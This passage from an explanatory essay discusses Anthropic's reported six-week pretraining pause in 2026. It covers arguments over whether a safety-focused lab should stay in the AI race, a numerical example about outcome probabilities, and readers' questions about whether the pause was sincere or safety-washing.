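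Amodei admits that this strategy works better for the leading company and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic could also set an example from second place, as Amodei concedes in his essay. Mowshowitz thinks the safety practices Anthropic encourages others to copy are still far from adequate, so they don't justify speeding up the race.

A comment on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) uses a numerical example to argue for staying in the race. If advanced AI has an 80% chance of turning out well when Anthropic builds it first and a 60% chance when a rival does, then stopping alone looks like a mistake.

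That conclusion depends on how Anthropic affects everyone else. If it has an even chance of finishing first, the overall chance of a good outcome is 70%. If its departure would slow the race enough to raise its rivals' chance of a good outcome from 60% to 75%, leaving would be better. Nobody knows these numbers, and a company that believes it is unusually careful has a reason to choose numbers that favour it. The argument also supports a moderate slowdown by the leader, which is roughly what Anthropic says it is doing.

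### Insincerity

Another reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether the delay was "safety-washing". Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one generation of models and need the chips for later stages of training anyway, in which case it would be presenting a normal gap between runs as a safety measure. A third reader answered that someone inside the company would probably expose such a deception.

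The timing leaves this possibility open, since Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. But moving more than 100 engineers away from pretraining and related work would be a large sacrifice to support a false story. Anthropic also invited in METR, which published the awkward conclusion that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before. White says in the letter that Anthropic broadly agrees.

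The withdrawn compute check and the redactions are harder to reconcile with Anthropic's calls for outside scrutiny, though both could protect commercial secrets. Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that the company sometimes makes substantial sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes disappoints deeply. That fits the record better than a simple charge of lying. Competition seems to explain most of the gap between Anthropic's promises and its actions, and a sincere belief that also suits its business seems to contribute.

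Anthropic could answer the charge of insincerity fairly easily. Its embedded evaluators could confirm when it had planned to start the delayed run and how it used the reserved chips instead, without revealing how it trains its models.
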